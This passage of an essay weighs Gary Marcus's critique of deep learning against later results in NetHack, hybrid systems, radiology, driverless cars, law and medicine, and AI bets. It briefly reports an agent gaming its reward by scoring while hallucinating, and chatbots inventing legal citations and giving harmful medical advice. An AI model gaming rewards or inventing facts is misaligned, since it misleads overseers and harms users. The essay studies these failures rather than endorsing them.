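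The best entry in the neural track, RAPH, was a hybrid. Hand-written rules decided when to eat, explore or fight, and only the fighting used a trained network. As Marcus would have predicted, it finished ahead of the best purely neural entry, by the company Kakao Brain, in which networks learned the whole game by trial and error. But a purely symbolic program, AutoAscend, beat them both. Marcus wrote that symbols had defeated deep learning and did not mention that the leading "deep learning" entry was the kind of hybrid he recommended. AutoAscend's programmers saw "huge potential" in replacing their combat formula with a trained model.

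None of these programs played well. Hambro and colleagues describe 5,300 as only just above a beginner's score, and people who win the game score 6.98 million on average. The score was also a poor measure of progress. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) points out that a player can keep raising it indefinitely without leaving the first level. Several teams in 2021 kept their characters near the top of the dungeon because weak characters survived longer there, though many then starved. The contest mainly compared how well programs survived the early game.

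### Explanations for the result

Marcus suspected the explanation was that each dungeon is new, so a player can't memorize the board and needs "a reasonably deep understanding" of the things in the game and how they relate. That would fit his older complaint that neural networks do poorly on cases outside the range of their training examples.

But the networks had trained on newly generated dungeons too. Each of Kakao Brain's networks had trained for 10 billion steps, so the contest's random dungeons were no stranger than the ones it had practiced in. If novelty was the problem, a network should have played much better in dungeons it had already seen, but the contest was not set up to test that.

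Hambro and colleagues gave more specific reasons. Programmers who knew NetHack could write their knowledge directly into a program, including a strategy called "Find Minetown", but nobody had a good way to give a network the contents of the NetHack Wiki. Networks also had to discover long plans by pressing keys almost at random, with few rewards along the way. When a reward did come, the training method had to identify which of thousands of earlier keystrokes had led to it, which was still an unsolved problem.

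The first of these points supports Marcus's argument about written knowledge. It gives less support to his claim about understanding, because it was the programmers who understood the game. They had worked out what was safe to eat and when to pray, and AutoAscend followed their instructions. In the 2021 contest, a few months of expert programming produced better play than a few months of training.

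More training would probably have narrowed the gap. During the contest, the best median score in the neural track rose to nearly five times the median of the organizers' 2020 baseline. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) tested a system that learns reusable skills, and its scores were still rising after 30 billion training samples. This shows that learning from play had not reached its limit at the scale of the contest, but not how far the 2021 networks would have got, because the later system used a newer method as well as more practice.

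### NetHack in 2025 and 2026

Systems that learn NetHack purely from play still cannot finish it. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, from April 2026, treats the game as unsolved and rewards exploration instead of score. Such systems also exploit weaknesses in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to reach a character called the Oracle. It got credit while hallucinating, a state in which the game displays creatures as something else, because the reward function checked only for an Oracle symbol beside the agent.

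Language models, unlike the networks of 2021, have read a great deal about NetHack, but that doesn't make them good at playing it. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on the game. When the models chose single keystrokes, their average progress through the game was 0.69 percent. When they instead called 78 skills written in Python, such as "explore" and "fight_melee", progress rose to 1.98 percent and the cost per game fell by 86 percent. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14, reached the fourth level in 84 percent of games with the skills and in 3 percent without them.

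This comparison is better evidence for hybrids than the 2021 contest, because the neural network stays the same and only the symbolic part changes. The gap also grew with training, as two small models that practiced with the skills gained about seven times as many dungeon levels as when they practiced with keystrokes alone. But even with the skills, the models came nowhere near winning, and the hand-written code didn't cover every situation. In one game, a guard demanded that GPT-5 drop its gold, which none of the skills could do. GPT-5 went back to single keystrokes, dropped the gold, left the vault and resumed exploring with the skills.

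By then, models could also write such code for themselves. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had six models play rounds of ten games as a Valkyrie, with an expert guide to consult. After each round, a model could revise its notes and programs for the next, while its parameters stayed fixed. Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 in the first three rounds to about 5,800 in the last five of 41 rounds. None of the other five models' scores reliably rose. These means for a single character are not comparable with AutoAscend's 5,300, which was a median over all characters, easy and hard.

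One of Claude Opus 5.5's improvements appears to be strong evidence for the argument that AI needs symbols. In an early game, it prayed at the wrong moment and died. It then added a rule to pray only through its own control program, which blocks risky prayers. Nine rounds later, with 8 of 94 hit points left, it waited until the program allowed a prayer and was fully healed.

In another game in the same study, an open door appeared on the screen as a dash, which can also mean a wall. GPT-5.6 Sol had written a route planner that never treated this door as passable, so the model declared the level sealed and finished with 119 points. Claude Opus 5.5's program got stuck at the door too, but the model detected the problem, used a different command to walk through and scored 15,718. Here the rule failed on an unusual case and the neural network handled it, the opposite of what the essay would lead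 readers to expect. The amount of code didn't explain the results either. At one point Claude Opus 5 had three times as much code as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored about a fifth as many points.

On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this was the first win by a language-model agent. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server, could consult the game's source code, and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. In January, Kenny had been convinced that a person would have to build the perfect interface by hand for a model to win. Instead, Astra wrote all the software between itself and the game, including helper programs for the tedious parts, and Kenny did not read the code.

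The gap that impressed Marcus in 2021 has closed, though not because networks learned to do without symbols. Astra relied on ordinary programs, as AutoAscend had, but a neural network wrote Astra's. Whether that counts for or against Marcus depends on a question that Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun raised three months after his essay.

### Built in or learned

The fullest reply to the essay was *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, which Browning and LeCun published in the magazine Noema in June 2022. They agreed with Marcus that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, and that existing models did so unreliably, as DALL-E's muddled pictures showed. For them, the question was whether people have to build this ability in or a network can learn it.

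Back-propagation adjusts a network in small steps, which works only if a small change in the parameters makes a small change in the output. Explicit rules don't behave like this. For example, moving the brackets in (3 − 2) − 1 to make 3 − (2 − 1) changes the result from 0 to 2, with no intermediate values to guide the adjustment. A hand-built module for symbols therefore cannot learn in the same way as the network around it. Browning and LeCun feared that such a module would become a bottleneck, since all reasoning would have to pass through it, and that it would rule out solutions no programmer had thought of.

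Browning and LeCun traced the disagreement to psychology. They placed Marcus among the nativists, who hold that people are born with much of their basic understanding of the world. On this view, the capacity for symbols comes first, and words and numerals build on it. Empiricists think that animals get by with general learning, imagining what might happen next and choosing accordingly, and that humans invented symbols later in order to cooperate. On the empiricist view, a child who learns to multiply on paper, carrying digits from column to column, is picking up a cultural practice, which a neural network could also learn from examples.

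Browning and LeCun thought this difference explained why the two camps interpreted the same failures differently. Those who think symbolic reasoning comes in degrees see a model that manages it half the time as having made progress, while those who think a system either has the machinery or lacks it see the successes as imitation and the failures as evidence that the machinery is missing. Browning and LeCun wrote that "it seems wise not to mistake hurdles for walls" and listed earlier obstacles that critics had taken for walls but researchers had overcome. Simple networks could not compute certain functions until back-propagation arrived in the 1980s. Larger ones were hard to train, then lacked data and computing power, and then needed too many hand-labeled examples.

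The list includes only problems that researchers solved, so we cannot use it to estimate how often such problems turn out to be solvable. Browning and LeCun also did not explain how a network would come to use symbols reliably, except to suggest more varied training data, better prediction of the world and a larger working memory. They repeated LeCun's view that scaling was not enough. They did not want researchers to stop working on hybrids, though 40 years of work on them had produced no "silver bullet".

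### Marcus's answer

Marcus replied in Noema that August. Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, complained that Browning and LeCun had misdescribed him in several ways:

- They wrote that he thought deep learning "incapable of further progress". His view was that it was the wrong tool for certain jobs, such as reasoning and compositionality.
- They wrote that, for him, a system without symbol manipulation at the start would never have it. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he had called it unlikely that the ability is learned, but had not ruled it out.
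- They took him to regard symbolic reasoning as all-or-nothing. He pointed to MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that was purely symbolic and still reasoned with quantities.
- They described a hybrid as a fixed module placed on top of a network. Researchers were in fact trying many arrangements, such as extracting rules from trained networks or translating rules into them.

These are mostly fair corrections. On progress, though, the title of his own essay had invited the misreading.

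His main point was that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid." A network that learns to manipulate symbols combines neural and symbolic processing, whether the symbolic part was learned or built in. He therefore read the Noema essay as a surrender. In 2015, LeCun, Hinton and Bengio had written in Nature that operations on large vectors should replace rule-based manipulation of symbols, but LeCun was now calling symbol manipulation necessary.

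That reading overstates what LeCun conceded. LeCun and Browning wanted a machine to use symbols correctly, as people do on paper, but did not accept that it must contain variables and rules. In Noema, neither side examined the inner workings of a trained network to see whether it contains anything like a variable.

Marcus wrote that "of course" symbol manipulation could be learned, but he thought some of it was probably built in. In experiments in his laboratory, infants who had heard a pattern in made-up syllables recognized the same pattern in new ones, long before any schooling. Networks with a little built-in structure also learn faster. One example is LeCun's best-known invention, the convolutional network, whose design assumes that a feature can appear anywhere in an image. LeCun's new blueprint for AI even included a hard-wired module for discomfort, so Marcus wondered why LeCun objected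 to building in symbols.

Marcus then sorted systems into three groups. Some have symbol manipulation built in, as programming languages do. Others lack it but can acquire it from suitable training. The rest cannot fully acquire it no matter how they are trained, and current deep learning seemed to him to belong in this group. His evidence included Minerva, a Google model that scored 50 percent on a hard high-school mathematics exam but struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

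Only the last claim could be tested on later systems, and it has not held up well. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. The proofs required long chains of exact symbolic steps on problems the models had not seen before. This doesn't prove that the models would multiply every pair of numbers correctly, but if they belong in the third group, being in it is less of a handicap than Marcus thought.

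His concession also made his position harder to test. He wrote that whatever new ideas researchers added would "by definition" be part of a built-in foundation for learning symbols. Every learning system has some built-in design, so on those terms no success could count against his position.

### Which later systems are hybrids

Marcus and his critics have since claimed some of the same successes. Both sides can do so because explicit rules enter at a different point in each of four kinds of system.

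| System | What the neural network does | Where explicit rules come in | Are the rules at work when it answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts a protein's shape | Geometry designed into the network | Yes, inside the network |
| AlphaGeometry | Suggests points and lines to add | A separate deduction program | Yes |
| Models that run code | Write the code | The code, and the software that runs it | Yes, as a tool |
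| DeepSeek R1 | Works out and writes the answer | A program that marked its answers in training | No |

In 2022, Marcus cited AlphaFold 2 as a hybrid because DeepMind's researchers had built in careful three-dimensional representations of molecules. These are closer to the assumption in a convolutional network than to a symbolic expression like x = y + 2, and a network with such assumptions still trains in the usual way. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, is a problem for the argument that built-in structure is what counts. DeepMind removed much of the special geometry and had the network work directly on the positions of atoms, and the new version handled more kinds of molecules and was more accurate on many of them.

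AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, is a hybrid by any definition. A symbolic program deduces everything it can from a geometry problem by fixed rules. If it hasn't found a proof, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the symbolic program alone solved 14. DeepMind also used the symbolic program to generate the language model's 100 million training examples. This is the kind of success Marcus had hoped for. But eighteen months later, the olympiad models of 2025 solved that year's geometry problem without a separate deduction program.

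Models that write and run code are the most important case, because by late 2026 so much of AI works this way. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four agents finished the game in 27 hours and 14 minutes. They died 605 times and wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters. No person wrote any game logic or assigned roles, but the agents did use a standard library for Minecraft bots.

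Marcus counts models with such tools as neurosymbolic, and in 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated the approach by accident. He has a good case, because the programs have variables, operations and bindings in exactly his sense, and the agents could hardly have managed without them. But the network learned to program from examples, without a symbolic module designed for the task. Browning and LeCun had said that a network could learn to use symbols this way. Astra's NetHack win likewise bears out both Marcus's view that symbols would be useful and his critics' view that a network could produce them.

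The rules are harder to find in DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A simple program set the reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the model's code on test cases. During training, the share of problems R1-Zero solved on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. Marcus counts these rule-based rewards as neurosymbolic too. However, someone who downloads R1 gets only the neural network, not the program that marked its answers.

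If a training signal from a program makes a system a hybrid, a great many systems are hybrids. A program also checked the labels that the image networks of 2012 produced during training, and back-propagation itself is algebra that a computer carries out by rule. Browning and LeCun had dismissed a similar argument as "semantics" in 2022. Marcus's view has some merit, because a checker for mathematics or code can grade any number of new attempts exactly, while a set of labeled photographs is fixed. Training with such a checker may give the network some of the generality of the checker's rules. Even so, R1 is poor evidence that a machine needs symbolic components while it reasons.

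The same question applies to the computer-checked proofs of 2026. If a model writes a whole proof and the checker only confirms it, the model did the reasoning. If the model submits hundreds of attempts and corrects each one using the errors the checker reports, the checker is helping to find the proof.

Asking what a system loses without its symbolic part is more useful than asking whether it is a hybrid. Language models playing NetHack lost about two-thirds of their progress without the hand-written skills. AlphaGeometry could not deduce anything without its symbolic program. R1 doesn't need its checker to answer questions, but it would not have learned to reason so well without it. The olympiad models of 2025 had no deduction program to call on, but they came from companies that use automatic checkers in training. The models' results show that a network can reason well without symbolic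 help while answering, but not that it could have learned to do so without any.

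## How the technology fared in radiology, driving, law and medicine

Marcus argued for hybrids and warned that deep learning suited low-stakes uses but not work such as radiology and driving, where one error can kill. By late 2026 people were using it in both fields, and for legal work and medical advice, though the amount of human checking varied widely.

### Radiology

Marcus opened the essay with a 2016 talk in which Hinton predicted that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years and advised against training more of them. Hinton had also allowed for ten years, or until 2026, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but Marcus left that out. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the talk, argues that Hinton was within his expertise when he predicted that AI would take over diagnosis from images, but that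 whether hospitals should stop training radiologists also depended on things he knew much less about.

The advice was bad. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 percent over the decade, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, and there is still a shortage. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9 percent in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

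Hinton's prediction about how well AI would perform the task was much more accurate. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Knowable Magazine, which reports these figures, considers Hinton right that doctors now work with AI that matches or exceeds their performance. The number of devices is weak evidence for this, because many only draft reports or move urgent scans to the front of the queue.

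A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, is better evidence. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. Lång's team randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this routine or to one in which AI software first scored each image for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. The final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, covered cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which radiologists might have caught earlier. There were 1.55 of these per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that the reduced workload led to more missed cancers.

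A radiologist still read every image in that trial, so the trial does not show that the software could have worked alone. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, explained to Knowable Magazine why human readers would still be useful even if a machine were more accurate. He imagined a tool that finds 95 percent of the nodules on a lung scan, while radiologists find 90 percent. The radiologist would still catch some of the 5 percent that the tool missed. If the two made their mistakes independently, together they would miss only 0.5 percent.

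The machine's answer influences the radiologist, so their mistakes are not independent. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by showing 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers rated 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Keeping a person in the loop, which Marcus favored for radiology, is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. To catch an error, the reader has to overrule a system that is nearly always right and gives no reasons, which is the "black box" problem he described.

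General-purpose models were much worse than specialized tools until recently. In September 2025 Suvrankar Datta and colleagues tested radiologists and GPT-5 on 50 difficult cases. The radiologists diagnosed 83 percent correctly, and GPT-5 diagnosed 30 percent. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51 percent on the same cases, ahead of the trainee radiologists at 45 percent. Those models were about a year old by December 2026, so the scores are better evidence of how fast models improved than of the current gap with radiologists.

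Even software that read scans perfectly would not have eliminated the need for radiologists, who also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some of whom carry out procedures. Herpfer argues that when software speeds up the reading, radiologists spend more time on their other work. They also get more scans to read, partly because AI has made imaging faster and cheaper. Caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Private insurers often have similar limits, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and hospitals worry about who would be liable for a missed tumor.

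The remark that "not a single radiologist has been replaced" was a fair answer to Hinton's advice but a poor measure of how well deep learning worked, because US payment rules would have kept radiologists employed however good or bad the software was. European regulators were more permissive. Within weeks of the essay, the Lithuanian company Oxipit won European approval for a system that reports on healthy-looking chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he expected radiologists to work alongside AI. His position is close to what Marcus described in 2022 as the consensus, that people and machines complement each other.

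### Driverless cars

Marcus's main example from driving was a Tesla that failed to recognize a person holding a stop sign, because he thought the scene was too different from its training data. He also warned in Nautilus that the tens of billions of dollars the industry had put into scaling might be "for naught" if scaling did not lead to safe driverless cars.

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, passed 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, double its figure for April 2025, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. By October it was operating in 15 US cities. California publishes the most detailed figures, which Hubbard (2026) analyzes in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides there in September, 50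 percent more than a year earlier. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

Waymo reports that its driverless cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Its comparison covers 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026, and uses estimates for human drivers. The difference was 841 crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars were in about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles, and that human drivers would have been in about 1,026, or one every 260,000 miles. The reduction was 93 percent for crashes that injured pedestrians and 95 percent for crashes that caused serious injury or death.

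Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result. Carol Flannagan, who studies road safety at the University of Michigan, supports the method. In a comment that Waymo published with an earlier version, Flannagan said the company now drives enough miles for direct comparison and takes care to compare like with like. The data Waymo must report to California are also consistent with the analysis. Waymo's cars had 201 collisions of any kind in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. Deaths are still too rare to compare. US drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three over the total distance Waymo has driven.

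Marcus's standard, that a method is not good enough if a single error can kill someone, would also rule out human drivers. Passengers and pedestrians are better off if there are fewer serious errors overall, even if some of those that remain are ones no person would make. On that measure, the record contradicts the essay's suggestion that deep learning is too unreliable for driving.

The strange errors have continued, though. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some of them drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On November 6 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had passed school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. Waymo had changed its software a year earlier to prevent this, but most of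 the reported incidents came after the change, according to *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents during the 2025 school year and asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving or leaving, but Waymo refused. The company says it has had no citations over school buses since March 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

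Construction sites are the sort of unusual scene Marcus had in mind. School buses fit his explanation less well, because they stop on ordinary streets every school day and Waymo's cars must have encountered thousands of them. These incidents also show a gap in the crash statistics, which don't count a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting a child.

In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped behind the school bus, but a remote operator in Michigan who was helping it failed to recognize the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. The cars are "driverless" in that nobody inside is driving, but the service still needs people for situations the software can't resolve, so Waymo's safety record reflects the performance of both the cars and the remote staff.

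Waymo's cars don't rely on learning alone. They carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and they use detailed maps made in advance. In December 2025 the company described a large neural network that interprets the scene and proposes a path, and a separate layer that checks the path before the car follows it. Tesla has gone much further toward pure learning. In early 2024 it replaced about 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a neural network that works mainly from cameras. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo called the idea of turning driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit".

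Waymo's large lead gives some support to Marcus's view that driving needs more than a bigger network trained on more data. But Waymo also has better sensors and started years earlier, and nobody has run its cars without the checking layer to see how much difference it makes. Regulation also affects the race. Amazon's Zoox asked NHTSA to approve its vehicle and got permission in July 2026, while Tesla certified its Cybercab itself and is now under investigation (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Neither decision is much evidence of how well the cars drive.

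The warning about money has come true for some investors. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in October 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Marcus wrote in March 2024 that there was "still no commercial rollout", although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026, and it borrowed another $5 billion in October. It isn't clear that Waymo's investors will get their money back. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*), and Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger. Even so, Waymo plans to expand from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027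 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If Waymo fails, it will probably be because of the cost of the service rather than the safety problems Marcus expected.

### Automatic braking

Yann LeCun's favorite example of deep learning in cars is a more modest one, automatic emergency braking. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he recalls that carmakers adopted convolutional networks for image recognition within a few years of their success in 2012 and 2013, and used them in these braking systems. Europe has since made the systems mandatory. LeCun credits them with a 40 percent reduction in frontal collisions and says they made him proud. That figure is plausible, since the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, found that cars with automatic braking run into the back of other vehicles about half as often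 as cars without it.

LeCun somewhat overstates deep learning's role. Many braking systems also use radar, and some early ones used only radar. After a network recognizes the car ahead, conventional software typically calculates the time to impact and decides whether to brake.

Still, this is a good counterexample to the essay's division between low stakes and high stakes. A braking system works in situations where people die, and it does a great deal of good without being perfect. If it misses an obstacle, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it. Braking for no reason is dangerous, so engineers set the system to act only when its confidence is fairly high. It matters who deals with the errors, as well as how serious they can be. Marcus's caution about a network's mistakes was better placed for driverless taxis, which have nobody at the wheel to correct them.

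### Legal work

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, from March 2021, Altman wrote that programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years. Marcus answered, "Maybe, but maybe not." By March 2026, millions of people were using language models for both tasks. Altman had not said how good the programs would be, so on a literal reading he was right. Marcus objected in 2024 that no reliable version of such programs existed.

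Lawyers took up the technology quickly. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share of lawyers who said their offices used AI rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024. In the best trial of its effect, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues in 2025 gave 127 law students six realistic tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analyzing a complaint. The students did some tasks without AI, some with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and some with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. Both tools made the students much faster on most tasks and improved the quality of their work on several. The o1-preview model improved their legal analysis the most but also led to more invented material. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as much invented material as work done without AI.

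In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared AI products with lawyers on 200 legal research questions. The products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. This is a large change in under four years, since in 2022 Marcus was describing a model that couldn't reliably answer a question about a glass of juice. The products still missed about a quarter of the available marks, so they aren't safe to use unchecked.

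Invented court cases are the best-documented harm. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline, that cited six decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Despite the publicity, the problem continued, and by the end of 2025 the French researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court decisions from around the world that dealt with material that AI had made up. In October 2025 two US federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI on orders that the judges later withdrew because of errors.

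A text predictor can be expected to invent citations like these, because a citation has a standard form, with two names, a volume and a page, that a model can produce without any case behind it. Connecting the model to a database, which can show whether a case exists, helps, as Marcus's argument for hybrids would suggest, but errors remain. A tool can find a real case and still misreport what the court decided. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 questions to commercial tools that search legal databases. They found false statements, or citations that did not support the answer, in 17 percent of the responses from Lexis+ AI and 33 percent of those from Westlaw's research assistant. The tests date from 2024, and later tools are probably better.

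The number of bad filings shows that many users trust legal AI's output more than they should. We can't use it to work out how often legal AI fails, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI and checked properly. In law, the person who signs a document is responsible for it and anyone can look up a citation in a minute, but medical advice is much harder for the recipient to check.

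### Medical advice

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. The following month, *Nature Medicine* published a randomized trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford that tested how much such conversations help. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than the people who didn't use them.

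The models had the knowledge, but users left out important symptoms and didn't always pick the right suggestion from the several a model offered. This weakness differs from the ones in the essay, which blamed the network's lack of understanding. But a good doctor asks about what the patient hasn't mentioned, and these models did too little of that. The trial used GPT-4o and two other models from 2024, so a current model might do better.

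The technology has been more useful to doctors. In 2025 Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI reported on 39,849 patient visits. Half of the clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes in the background. As with automatic braking, a person did the work, and the tool alerted them only when it found a likely mistake. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say later that they felt better, so the study does not show that fewer errors led to better health.

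Bad advice has also hurt people. In August 2025 doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself by replacing table salt with sodium bromide for three months, after consulting ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet. The same month, the parents of Adam Raine alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicide and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The essay had given a similar example, of a GPT-3 chatbot that encouraged suicide. Single cases like these can't show how often the products cause harm, but they refute any claim that the products are safe for everyone.

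LeCun's explanation of such failures sounds much like the complaint Marcus made about outliers in 2022. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun says companies train language models on common questions, but there is always "a long tail" of others, on which a system that seemed smart "suddenly looks totally stupid".

The spread of chatbots and radiology software has had little to do with which is more accurate. A regulator reviewed the radiology tools, and researchers in Sweden tested them in a trial with more than 100,000 women, but US insurers will not pay for them to read scans without a radiologist. Anyone can ask a chatbot about a rash for free, and OpenAI avoids the rules for medical devices by saying that its product is not meant for diagnosis. The 230 million weekly users are evidence that people find the answers useful or convenient. Only comparisons of outcomes, such as Waymo's crash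 rates or Lång's count of missed cancers, can show whether the technology is good enough for work in which errors can be fatal.

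## Bets and lists of tasks AI would not manage

Results from hospitals, roads and courts took years to come in, and both sides could still interpret parts of them in their own favor. In a bet, however, two people agree beforehand on what will count. Less than three months after the essay, Marcus offered a bet with a date and a list of things to check, both of which the essay had lacked.

### The offer to Musk and Hinton's challenge

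At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 that it would not. He argued that seven years might well be too short to invent the methods AI still lacked and get them into products. He also guaranteed that Tesla would not ship a car in 2022 or 2023 that could drive itself anywhere, and he was right.

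Marcus defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence that is at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. To make that practical, he adapted a list he had just written with Ernest Davis. It names five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and motives that go beyond the literal text
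- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing together existing libraries
- take any proof from the mathematical literature and convert it into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to manage all three, since three separate systems would not be general. That is a reasonable reading of "general", but he added it two years after making the offer.

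The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other experts raised the pot to $500,000 within days. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on its website, which already hosted a related bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. Musk is not known to have replied. In April 2024 he predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered him a $1 million bet. Marcus wrote in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor then proposed raising the amount to $10 million. On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he had offered another $1 million bet and again heard nothing.

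Geoffrey Hinton had meanwhile asked for such a list. On June 1, 2022, the day after Marcus's letter to Musk, he appeared with the Berkeley professor Pieter Abbeel in The Robot Brains Podcast's *Geoff Hinton on revolutionizing artificial intelligence... again* (2022). According to techlife.app's *Gary Marcus Publicly Yells That Hinton And Musk*, he said that people who think deep learning has hit a wall should list what it cannot do, and that five years later it would have done those things. techlife.app's wording is almost certainly not Hinton's own, so only the gist is safe to use. The article seems to have been translated from English into another language and back, since it has "pulse neural network" where the podcast's list of topics has "spiking neural networks".

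Marcus replied on Twitter about a week later that he and Davis had already written a list. Under Hinton's time limit, deep learning systems would have to complete the tasks on it by June 2027. But the list covers any kind of AI, while Hinton was talking about deep learning. If a hybrid system managed three of the tasks, Marcus would lose the bet he offered Musk but could still argue that AI had needed symbols.

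### Following a film or a novel

Marcus first proposed the film test in The New Yorker in 2014. Ten years later, Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 Pro a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton and asked about the moment when someone takes a piece of paper out of a pocket. The model gave the right time and read the writing on the paper. In May 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 84.8 percent on Video-MME, a set of four-choice questions about 900 videos, some of them an hour long. So models could find and combine details in long videos well before late 2026. The results are weaker evidence that models understand motives, because picking one of four answers is easier than explaining why a character lied.

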